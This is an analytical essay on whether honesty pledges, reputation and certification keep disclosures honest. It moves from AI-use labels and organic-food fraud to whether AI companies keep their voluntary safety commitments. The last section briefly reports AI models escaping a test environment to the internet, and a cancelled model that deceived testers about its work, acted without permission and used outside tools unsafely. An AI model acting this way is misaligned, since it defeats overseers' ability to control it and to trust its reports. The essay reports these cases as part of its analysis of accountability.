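A journal or marketplace could try to make lying more uncomfortable by asking people to promise honesty. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2023), in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, tested this in seven experiments with 7,566 people in the UK, the US and Mexico. Some participants typed out a promise to tell the truth before playing a dice or mind game. The promise lowered the odds of reporting a better-paid result by about a fifth, a small effect of 0.13 standard deviations. The effect was only about half as large (0.07 standard deviations) among people assigned a partner, who usually shared the winnings. Pledges may therefore be less effective for co-authored papers and studio projects, where a false disclosure also benefits colleagues.

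*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment that compared 21 pledges among 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned money in a sorting task, then reported their earnings and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax. The researchers knew the true earnings, so they could see who had lied. Without a pledge, 31.3% of people understated their earnings, and the average share declared was 82.3%. Across all the pledges, that average rose to 86.2%.

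In the best pledge, people promised to be honest about the exact figure they were about to report, and only 18.5% of those who took it lied. Appeals to honour, character, trust or empathy had no clear effect. A marketplace could copy the best pledge by asking sellers to promise to tell the truth about whether they used an image generator, rather than to promise authenticity in general. But the advantage of specific wording is uncertain, because the researchers found no pledge significantly better than a plain promise to give honest information after correcting for the number of comparisons.

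The best pledge in the tax game reduced lying by 41%. Suppose a pledge made AI users 41% less likely to lie at any given premium. In the illustration with equal numbers of makers who use AI and makers who don't, the share of AI users who lie would fall from 37% to 24%, and the share of labels that are true would rise from 73% to 81%. Lying would fall by a bit less than 41% because a more trustworthy label earns a higher premium, which gives AI users more reason to lie.

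Disclosure differs from a tax game because a false statement misleads a particular reader or customer. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested a truth-telling oath in a game where one participant could deceive another. The share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% with the oath, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.070 in a one-sided test).

The evidence outside the laboratory is weaker. According to Zickfeld and colleagues, field studies of pledges against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud have found mixed results or no effect. People may also sign a routine form without thinking about it. In the survey by Mohapatra and Pruthi, 71% of computer scientists expected a disclosure to include a statement of responsibility, but only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures had one. The identical paragraph in 95 ICLR papers included one, but a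 pasted promise probably had little effect on anyone's conscience.

### When a lie puts future business at risk

A seller with no conscience may still tell the truth to keep customers. Suppose a lie earns an extra *g*, customers discover it with probability *β*, and discovery would cost *V* in future profits. For somebody who cares only about money, honesty pays when

*βV* > *g*

In the portrait market, the illustrator earns 4 on a portrait she draws and sells for 10. She could earn 9 by secretly generating it, so her gain from cheating, *g*, is 5. If she would lose 50 future commissions when exposed, their value to her, *V*, is 200, and she earns more by being honest only if the chance of exposure is above 2.5%. If the chance is 1%, she must stand to lose more than 125 future commissions, and if it is 0.1%, more than 1,250. As the chance approaches zero, no realistic amount of future business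 is enough.

Frequent lying makes getting caught more likely. Someone who tells 50 lies, each with a 1% chance of discovery, has about a 40% chance of being caught at least once. But each lie also earns another 5, so the incentive to lie about the next portrait stays much the same.

Reputation is better at keeping claims honest when the truth eventually comes out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* gives the example of financial analysts, who exaggerate less when accurate recommendations bring them more pay and a better reputation. Investors can later compare a recommendation with the share price, but a portrait buyer may never be able to check a claim about AI use. Readers don't seem to notice hidden AI use either. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants who weren't told about the AI trusted altered posts as much as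 human-written ones.

False accusations further weaken the incentive to be honest, because honesty then gives less protection. Suppose the illustrator gains 5 from each lie, has 200 at stake, and customers discover 3% of her lies. Each lie then carries an expected loss of 6, so she does better by being honest. But if customers also wrongly turn against her over 1% of her honest portraits, telling the truth lowers her risk by only two percentage points. That saves her an expected 4, which is less than she would gain by lying.

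Some sellers also have more to lose than others. An illustrator with five commissions left before retirement has only 20 to lose, as does a shop that can reopen under another name after five sales. Well-known companies have more to lose, but perhaps less than it seems. In the *AI-washing* (2025) experiment, people felt much more betrayed by a firm that falsely denied using AI (5.51 on the study's scale) than by one that truthfully denied it (4.37). But a firm that already uses AI can only be honest by admitting it, and firms that did so scored 5.06. If customers react this way, a firm caught lying about its AI use loses only a little more goodwill than one that admits it.

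### Do these conditions hold for AI use?

The size of the premium matters most where exposure is unlikely. In the illustration with equal numbers of makers, doubling the premium for known human work from 10 to 20 would raise the share of AI users who lie from 37% to 62%. The temptation to lie can be strong in practice. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a crowdfunding experiment, found that people were far less willing to back projects with high AI involvement. They preferred explicit disclosures to vague ones, mainly because explicit creators seemed more competent. Creators may therefore do best by claiming modest AI use in precise terms, even if the claim is false.

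People in the experiments by Abeler and colleagues exaggerated more when nobody could see the true draw, so anonymity should make lying easier. An anonymous shop owner has no audience that knows the truth, while a researcher often has co-authors who saw how the work was done and might discourage a lie. But co-authors also share the benefits of publication, and the honesty pledge worked less well on people with partners. It's unclear which effect is stronger.

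Social norms seem to work mainly by changing what people think they have to declare. Abeler and colleagues shifted, by more than 20 percentage points, participants' beliefs about how often others reported the winning result, but this did not significantly change what the participants reported. In a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, which Mohapatra and Pruthi cite, the likely reasons for not disclosing AI use included that it had become normal and that the researchers considered it appropriate. The findings are compatible because everybody in the laboratory knew which result they had drawn, whereas AI users have to decide what counts as AI use.

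Researchers often disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a survey in which 57% of researchers accepted AI help for a human peer reviewer, such as answering questions about the manuscript, but more than 60% rejected an initial review written by AI. A researcher who thinks a particular use is acceptable and ordinary may leave it out of a disclosure without feeling dishonest, so an aversion to lying won't prompt them to disclose it.

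People also forget which parts of their work came from AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people developed ideas and wrote with or without AI. A week later, many misremembered whether they or the AI had produced particular ideas and sentences, especially when they had combined their own work with the AI's. An author who fills in a disclosure form months after the first draft could easily make a false statement in good faith.

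Conscience can even discourage disclosure. Ahmetoglu and colleagues report that students who felt guiltier about using AI at all were less willing to disclose their use, perhaps because silence felt more comfortable than admitting it.

More specific questions can help when authors forget or the rules are unclear. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form called DAISY that takes authors through their possible uses of AI and then drafts a statement. In a test with 31 authors, these statements were on average 127 characters longer than those written without the form and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. The authors felt no less comfortable disclosing their use. Specific questions should also deter people who dislike lying from hiding their use, since they would have to give a false answer rather than just leave something out. Someone who doesn't mind lying can still answer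 "no" to every question.

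## What do organic labels show about "made without AI" labels?

Organic farmers have much the same problem as the illustrator. Their customers pay extra for the farmer not to do certain things, such as spray weedkiller, but can't see the difference in the food. Organic grain looks like any other grain but can cost two or three times as much, according to Pfankuch of South Dakota News Watch. Unlike human-made labels, which are new, organic labels have more than two decades of national rules, inspections and fraud cases behind them.

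### From a loose word to a legal standard

In the early 1990s, people in the American food business disagreed about what "organic" meant, according to a Kansas City Star investigation carried in Salina Post's *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020). A farmer with a looser definition than the customer's could mislead without lying, as could an author who thinks "made without AI" allows a chatbot for brainstorming. In 1990 Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act, which required the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to define the term. The department published its rules in December 2000, and they took effect in October 2002. By 2021, Americans were buying more than $63 billion of organic products a year, according to USDA's *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023).

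A shared definition doesn't help much if farmers only have to declare that they meet it. Warranties and reputation protect organic shoppers as poorly as they protect portrait buyers. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim (2019) note in *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection* that economists often consider credible outside certification the only solution.

False labels also reduce demand for products that really are organic. Suppose shoppers would pay between nothing and $10 extra for a bag of flour they knew was organic, with the amounts spread evenly across that range. If every label is true and organic flour costs $4 more, 60% of shoppers buy it. If only 80% of the labels are true, a shopper who would pay $5 extra for flour they knew was organic would pay only $4 extra for labeled flour, so half of shoppers buy it. If half the labels are true, a fifth of shoppers buy it, and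 at 40% nobody does.

*False Labeling and its Ramifications for Organic Food Product Markets* (Giannakas, 2002) examines this problem. An earlier paper on genetically modified (GM) food, *Consumption effects of genetic modification* (Fulton and Giannakas, 2000), found that the case for compulsory labels depends partly on how much GM food sellers falsely label as GM-free. Shoppers buy less labelled food only if they know that false labels are common. If they don't know, demand holds up, but honest farmers still suffer because cheats can charge less.

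### How a farm keeps its certificate

USDA leaves most inspections to certifiers, which are private companies or government bodies that it approves and audits. Congressional Research Service's *Organic Agriculture Standards* (2025) counts 47,566 certified operations in January 2025 and describes how the system works:

1. A farm writes a plan for organic production and hires a certifier to review it.
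2. An inspector visits at least once a year and checks the fields and the records.
3. The certifier tests some samples for banned pesticides and other substances.
4. If it finds a violation, it sends a notice and usually lets the farm correct the problem.
5. If the farm doesn't comply, the certifier can suspend or revoke its certificate. USDA can also impose fines or refer the case for prosecution.

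Much of the inspection is a comparison of what a farm could have grown with what it sold, which inspectors call a mass-balance audit. In Modern Farmer's *Can You Trust the Organic Food Label?* (2023), Maine farmer Shepsi Eaton describes an inspector who spends a few hours walking around every plot and asks how much seed the farm bought, how much land it planted, and how much it harvested and sold. A farm with 100 acres that yield 150 bushels each can't honestly sell 40,000 bushels.

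Laboratory tests can show that a plant is genetically modified, but no test shows directly that a farmer grew it organically. Pesticide residues often wash away before anybody takes a sample, and a positive result can come from accidental contamination. USDA's *Organic Insider* describes a 2025 case in which Mexican raspberries tested positive for a banned substance because the grower had used the same sprayer on non-organic onions and hadn't cleaned it properly. The grower's customers lost 191 cartons of fruit, and the grower had to give up certification of the contaminated fields.

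### Eleven million bushels of grain

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer and grain dealer, sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142 million between 2010 and 2017. He falsely labelled over 90% of it as organic, according to *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa. His certified fields made his story believable, but he also bought ordinary grain from other growers, mixed organic and non-organic grain, and sold crops from certified fields that had been sprayed with chemicals banned in organic farming. In 2016, his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States.

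The Star traced the scheme to 2006 or 2007, so it ran for about a decade. Constant's certifier approved his operation throughout, and one of its inspectors, who knew him personally, found nothing wrong. In 2007 a customer's tests showed that a railcar of his organic soybeans was genetically modified. The customer reported this to its own certifier, the state of Nevada, but never heard of any result. Constant responded by selling only grain that would pass a GM test. In 2010, USDA's inspector general reviewed four certifiers responsible for 5,000 operations and found that none tested for residues.

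A competitor finally exposed him after noticing that he was selling too much organic grain at too low a price. Investigators found that he didn't have enough organic land to grow that much. A judge sentenced him to 122 months in prison in 2019, and he agreed to forfeit $128 million.

Prosecutors estimated that consumers paid at least $250 million, and perhaps more than $1 billion, for the resulting products, according to Global News' *Head of America's largest organic food fraud scheme sentenced to 10 years*. The judge said that honest organic farmers couldn't compete with his prices. Shoppers didn't know about the fraud, so they kept buying while honest growers lost sales.

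The case doesn't show how common fraud is. Constant stood out because he sold so much. A competitor or a mass-balance audit would be unlikely to detect a farmer who secretly sprayed one certified field and sold a normal harvest.

Other evidence doesn't give a reliable fraud rate either. *Fraud or drift?* (2015), from the Genetic Literacy Project, a website often critical of organic farming, reports a USDA finding that 43% of organic foods contained prohibited substances. Some of that could be fraud, but pesticides also drift from neighbouring fields. At the end of 2023, 69% of USDA's open complaint cases involved uncertified businesses calling their products organic, and 12% involved suspected fraud.

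### Did tougher enforcement work?

USDA published the Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in 2023 and began enforcing it in March 2024. Certifiers must now make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the operations they certify, carry out a mass-balance audit at every annual inspection, and trace products back to the previous certified business. Every organic import needs an electronic certificate that USDA can compare with customs records.

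The rule also requires importers and many brokers to be certified. Brokers didn't need certificates before, so after USDA revoked those of a South Dakota business, the people behind it set up new brokerage firms and carried on the fraud. One man pleaded guilty after prosecutors accused him of selling $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds between 2012 and 2018.

*National Organic Program (NOP) Update for the National Organic Standards Board (NOSB)* (Tucker, 2026) reports 302,599 import certificates between March 2024 and early December 2025. In 2025, 95% of the certificates and customs filings matched. Officials diverted 12,000 metric tons of products, worth about $7.7 million, from the organic to the conventional market that year. From January to June 2026, they blocked another 417 metric tons worth over $8.3 million, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Organic Insider* (2026).

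Paperwork can match even when the product isn't organic, so USDA combines the records with other checks. Another edition of USDA's *Organic Insider* reports that officials at the port of Long Beach refused more than 21 tons of pea protein after finding that one shipment had no valid import certificate and another contained a banned substance. Auditors also checked whether Uruguay, which sold $552 million of organic beef to the United States in 2025, had enough organic cattle to supply that much meat. It did, although they found some weaknesses in tracking.

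These results show that USDA can now find problems it would previously have missed, but not that fraud has fallen, because officials who search harder can block more products even when fraud is becoming rarer. The fines also remain small next to the possible gains. In the 2025 financial year, USDA resolved 700 cases and imposed just over $845,000 in fines, although it concentrated the fines on repeat offenders and large cases. Constant's falsely labelled grain was probably worth only half of what he charged, which would mean he gained around $70 million.

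Tucker lists poor data, uneven mass-balance audits and badly supervised subcontractors among the remaining problems. Enforcement also depends on having enough staff. The Cornucopia Institute, a watchdog, says in its *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting* (2026) that the government has cut staff at USDA and its organic programme by about 30%, and it doubts that the programme can do the extra enforcement it needs.

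### Who pays for certification?

Farms choose and pay their own certifiers, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient, since a strict one could lose customers. USDA's audits give them a reason to be strict, because a certifier that ignores violations can lose its approval. The Constant case doesn't show which incentive is stronger. His certifier said that he had gone to great lengths to deceive it, and the Star's account gives no sign that the certifier ignored the fraud to keep his business.

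Checks can burden honest farms too. Eaton's farm has to pay for certification and keep its records in a form that auditors can easily use. Some farms get help with these fees, but the National Organic Coalition's *Organic Advocates Make Their Voices Heard* (2026) describes members urging officials to release the money. USDA expected the 2023 rule to cost businesses about $19 million a year on average and to bring benefits of about $33 million.

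Creane and colleagues show that certification can do more harm than good even when it never approves a fake. To illustrate, suppose 500 sellers each offer one box of food as organic, but only half the boxes are organic. A genuine box costs $10 more to produce than an ordinary one. There are 1,000 shoppers, and the extra amount they would pay for a genuine box is spread evenly between $0 and $40.

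Without certification, the 500 keenest shoppers each pay $10 extra for a 50% chance of a genuine box. They value a genuine box at an extra $30 on average, so the 250 genuine boxes are worth $7,500 extra to them. These boxes cost $2,500 extra to produce, so the total gain is $5,000. If certification is free and perfect, the 250 keenest shoppers get all the genuine boxes. They value them at an extra $35 on average, so the total gain rises to $6,250.

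If a certificate costs more than $5 a box, the total gain is lower than it was without certification. Honest sellers will still pay up to $20 for one, because a certified box sells for $30 extra. Without it, they couldn't cover their costs, because shoppers assume that uncertified boxes are mostly fake and won't pay enough for them.

Wrongly rejecting honest sellers can do as much harm as charging them fees, because rejected sellers have to leave the market even if certification is free. In this example, the total gain falls below $5,000 once fewer than 191 of the 250 honest sellers pass.

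This result doesn't make a general case against certification, for two reasons. First, the total counts a dishonest seller's profit as a gain, so it ignores the unfairness to buyers who didn't get what they paid for. Second, the result concerns markets where honest sellers could survive without certification. Certification can do much more good where fakes have already driven honest sellers out, as in Akerlof's market.

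### What does a "Human Authored" mark guarantee?

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026, when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* (2026). Certification is free for members and costs others $10 a title.

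According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors sign an agreement that their book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. They may use a spellchecker, but not have AI rewrite whole sentences. They may brainstorm with AI only at a very high level, and using it to develop characters or plots goes against the spirit of the scheme. The mark doesn't cover the title or the index, so AI can produce those.

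The Authors Guild doesn't check the text of books, and it says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material. It relies instead on a public database, reports from readers and authors, and its own monitoring. Literary Hub describes authors submitting their work for third-party verification, which could give the wrong impression, because the third party verifies the author's identity rather than the text. Each book gets a registration number, and the Guild limits authors to ten titles a year unless they have special permission.

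Anyone who uses the label falsely breaks the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also be liable for consumer fraud. The Guild says it will ask retailers to remove such books and will sue if necessary. It estimates that enforcement could cost more than $100,000. Non-members pay $10 per title, so they would have to register 10,000 titles to cover $100,000.

The Guild rejects the criticism that its scheme is an honour system. It points out that authors also promise publishers that their books are original, and publishers don't independently verify this either. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a reader may recognise the original behind a plagiarised book, but an AI-generated book usually has no original to find.

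In Britain, the Society of Authors launched a similar "Human Authored" logo at the London Book Fair in March 2026, according to Travel Between the Pages' *Human Authored* (2026). It developed the scheme with the Guild, and authors can use it for free, according to Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026). They sign a declaration and appear in a searchable database. *AI and Copyright*, by the British law firm Wiggin, lists brainstorming among the permitted uses but doesn't include the Guild's requirement that it be at a very high level. Two books with a "Human Authored" logo may therefore have followed slightly different rules.

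Other marks differ more. The British start-up Books by People works with independent publishers on an "Organic Literature Certification". Authortegrity, a planned scheme described in Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, would analyse the text with AI and then have a person verify the result. But it would count a book as human-authored if people had created at least 50% of it. A book could pass this test and clearly break the Guild's rules, so readers face the same kind of confusion as organic shoppers did before a national standard.

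### Fields and files

| | USDA Organic | Authors Guild's "Human Authored" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Federal regulations | Terms of a private licence |
| Before the label | Written plan and inspection | Identity check and signed promise |
| Regular checks | Annual visits, surprise visits and some residue tests | Monitoring and reports of misuse, but no check of the text |
| Evidence | Land, seed, harvests, sales and residues | Drafts and notes, which authors needn't submit |
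| Limit on quantity | What the land can produce | Usually ten titles a year |
| Who pays | The farm, often with public help | Nobody for members, or $10 a title |
| Penalties | Lost certificate, fines and sometimes prison | Removal from sale, damages and possible fraud claims |

The biggest difference is that an organic farmer's records have to agree with those of other people, such as the shop that sold the seed and the mill that bought the grain. Constant could falsify his own books, but he couldn't create more certified land. An author has no similar supplies to account for. The closest equivalent may be an AI company's record of the author's prompts, which the Guild can't routinely access.

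The limit of ten titles a year is a crude form of mass balance. It would stop someone from registering 50 generated novels, but not from registering one and saying it took a year to write. A farmer who secretly sprays a single field could also pass a mass balance check, but an inspector might still find residues in the field.

AI detectors could be used like residue tests, and the Guild says it may buy one if it finds a reliable product. A positive result would still need investigation, because permitted help with grammar could leave traces of AI, just as a neighbour's pesticide leaves traces on an organic crop. Cheats would also adapt, as Constant did by switching to grain that passed GM tests. An author can run a manuscript through a detector and rewrite it before registering. The Guild could still use a detector to choose which works to examine, as ICLR's organisers planned to.

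### What could book labels borrow?

The Guild could carry out surprise inspections. Organic certifiers must visit at least 5% of operations unannounced, and the same share of the Guild's 5,000 titles would be 250 books. The Guild could ask the authors of those books for drafts, notes and letters from editors. An author who had generated a book with AI would then have to prepare false evidence or risk losing the mark. But the Guild would have to accept several kinds of evidence, or it would reject too many honest authors, as in the example based on Creane and colleagues.

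Identity checks already do some of what USDA achieved by certifying brokers, because they make it harder for someone who loses the mark to return under a new name, as the South Dakota grain sellers did. Extra checks after a violation would also be useful. One farm in USDA's *Settlement Agreements* agreed to two unannounced inspections over 24 months at its own expense. The Guild could similarly require an author who had broken its rules to document the next book.

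A common definition would be harder to copy. USDA can act against uncertified businesses that call their products organic, but the Guild controls only its own mark. An author who doesn't want to sign its agreement can still print "written without AI" on the cover for free. Consumer law might punish a proven lie, but it wouldn't make everybody use the same standard or show their drafts. Human-made labels would probably need legislation to do that, as organic labels did.

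Publishers could act as inspectors because they may see early drafts and know how an author works. The Guild now lets approved publishers license its mark for batches of titles. A publisher with hundreds of certified books has more to lose from a scandal than a single author. But it also profits from the label, so it has the same reason to be lenient as a certifier paid by the farm it inspects. Self-published authors may have nobody who saw the work in progress.

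Competitors may be less useful for catching false labels than they were in the grain market. The person who reported Constant could point to his prices and the quantity he sold. An author who suspects a rival of using AI may have only the book's style as evidence.

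## Do AI companies keep safety promises that outsiders cannot check?

The Authors Guild could ask a writer for drafts, but the public can't ask an AI company for its test logs or a list of the employees who can copy its models. Yet the largest developers have made public promises about testing and access to their models since 2023. Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, but others concern work that only the companies' own staff can see.

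### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), describe what they agreed to do:

- test models for dangers, using both their own staff and outsiders
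- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model without the company's safeguards
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks of AI to society
- support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

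The July version covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company whose next model trailed the leaders did not have to apply the promises to it. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and promised to publish frameworks with their methods for measuring severe risks and the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

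Some companies already had such frameworks. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous explainer, names Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from 2024. Their danger thresholds mainly concern bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests, judges its own compliance and can change the rules.

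### Which promises can an outsider check?

| Promise | Where companies made it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on a model's abilities and limits | White House, 2023 | Whether the report exists and when it came out |
| Reward people who report flaws | White House, 2023 | The terms of the reward scheme |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | White House, 2023 | Whether files carry a mark |
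| Publish a safety framework | Seoul, 2024 | The framework and its revisions |
| Test for dangerous abilities | White House, Seoul and company frameworks | What the company reports |
| Share information about risks with governments | White House, 2023 | Sometimes that an agreement exists |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Seoul and company frameworks | The thresholds that the company says a model has crossed |
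| Protect model weights | White House, Seoul and company frameworks | Very little, unless somebody steals them |

Companies can keep even visible promises in ways that achieve little. A year after the first White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people for reporting flaws but excluded important ones, such as tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said these schemes arguably complied because the commitments were worded so vaguely.

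Outsiders have more trouble checking promises about testing. Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC told Transformer that companies claimed to have tested their models comprehensively, but nobody outside knew the results or exactly what they had tested for. The commitments explicitly mentioned testing whether a model could copy itself, but Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Outsiders can't easily judge whether that was a reasonable substitute.

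Safety frameworks are easier to check when they use numbers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that xAI and the start-up Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other companies. If a framework names a public benchmark and a score, other people can run the benchmark on the released model, which they can't do with a threshold that depends on the company's overall judgement. But a company that cares only about the benchmark could train its model to pass it.

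### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

To measure whether companies had kept their 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence, and ignored leaks, press reports and analysis by outsiders. Two researchers independently judged each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

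OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple had the lowest, 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average was 54% in the published paper's summary and 53.3% in its detailed results.

Scores varied much more between indicators than these averages suggest.

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence |
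|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Tests for all the dangers named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |

Every company reported its models' abilities, which also helps advertise the models. Companies averaged 17% on securing model weights, the lowest average of the eight commitments. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of its three indicators.

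The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made audio and images. That figure is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may encourage safer practices. But the score measures documents, so members could also score higher because the Forum publishes guidance partly to help companies comply with their commitments, or because most members are large companies with plenty of people to write documents.

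### What does a zero mean?

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers did not find enough evidence in its own publications. A zero could mean that the company broke the promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done.

The researchers scored 16 companies on three weight-security indicators each, for a total of 48 possible points. The average score was 17%, so they found evidence for eight points. If every company told the truth, the companies kept between eight and 48 of these promises. The true number could be below eight if some companies lied, because a company that falsely described a security programme would also have earned the point.

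A company can score zero on a commitment it kept in secret, but secrecy is easier to justify for some commitments than for others. Security measures can protect model weights without being made public, and describing them in detail might help a thief. But a reward for reporting flaws only works if people know about it. Companies averaged 34% on the commitment to offer such rewards, and eight scored zero. Those eight probably broke their promise, unless the researchers missed something on the companies' websites.

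Even on weight security, companies can say something without giving away the details, since at least one company met each of the three indicators. For example, a company can announce that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how to evade it. If such an announcement is easy to make, customers have some reason to suspect a company that stays silent, as the theory of unravelling predicts. But some signatories largely don't develop models, and Wang and colleagues accept that the weight-security promise suited those companies badly.

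Points can also make a company look better than it is, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step and subtracted nothing for contrary behaviour. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify exactly what counts as evidence, suit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public verify what the company did. For example, each company could publish a report six months after signing. A company's failure to report would then be much easier to interpret, because the company could no longer explain it by saying that nobody had asked for a report.

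### Late reports and rewritten promises

A missing safety report is the easiest breach for an outsider to notice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

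Anyone could see that the reports were missing, but the definitions of "experimental" and "frontier" were flexible enough for the companies to argue that they had broken no promise. Illustrators can make a similar argument about what "made by hand" means.

Companies have also changed the promises themselves. The AI Downside points out that when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

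According to *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026), Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. The company had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk.

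These don't seem to be isolated cases. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to an outside review.

A more recent dispute concerns a promise with legal force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which California law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model and give it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra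 in September.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and the new document explained how its practices fit the regulations. The watchdog replied that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. By then OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet.

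All these cases involve documents that anyone can read or notice are missing. They therefore can't show how often companies break promises that outsiders can't check. A company could have poor or excellent security whether it published its reports on time or late.

### Are safety promises cheap talk?

A promise is cheap talk only if breaking it carries no penalty. Unlike sellers of a single portrait, companies can also openly withdraw a promise before they break it.

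Suppose that a company loses 10 by keeping a promise, for example through delayed sales. It loses 6 through criticism if it drops the promise openly, and 40 if it breaks the promise secretly and anybody finds out. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the expected loss from a secret breach is 20, so a company that cares only about these losses drops the promise openly. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is only 2, so the company breaks the promise secretly. It keeps the promise only if the loss from criticism is above 10 and the chance of discovery is above 25%.

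On this reasoning, an open revision is mild evidence that the company did not regard its promise as empty. Anthropic could have avoided the criticism of its policy change by leaving the old text online and ignoring it. Perhaps it expected its staff to notice, or its managers dislike lying. But the same reasoning implies that a company will keep a promise only while that does it fairly little harm. OpenAI's clause and Kaplan's explanation both mention competitors, whose behaviour can make a delay more damaging.

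Employees are the people most likely to discover a secret breach. In 2024, an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe, and had squeezed the testing into a week. Outsiders would have struggled to learn this from the released model.

Journalists and watchdogs work mainly from published documents. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its safety reports, and OpenAI had to explain itself in Fortune. This kind of scrutiny only works when a promise is specific, so companies have a reason to write vague ones.

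Customers can punish a company for dangers that they experience themselves. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at long tasks and writing, so the safety tests clearly mattered to the decision to cancel it.

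But users would soon have noticed an assistant that lied about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the model, whatever it had promised. We can learn less from this case about whether companies keep promises to secure model weights, because customers wouldn't notice weak security until after a theft, and possibly not even then.

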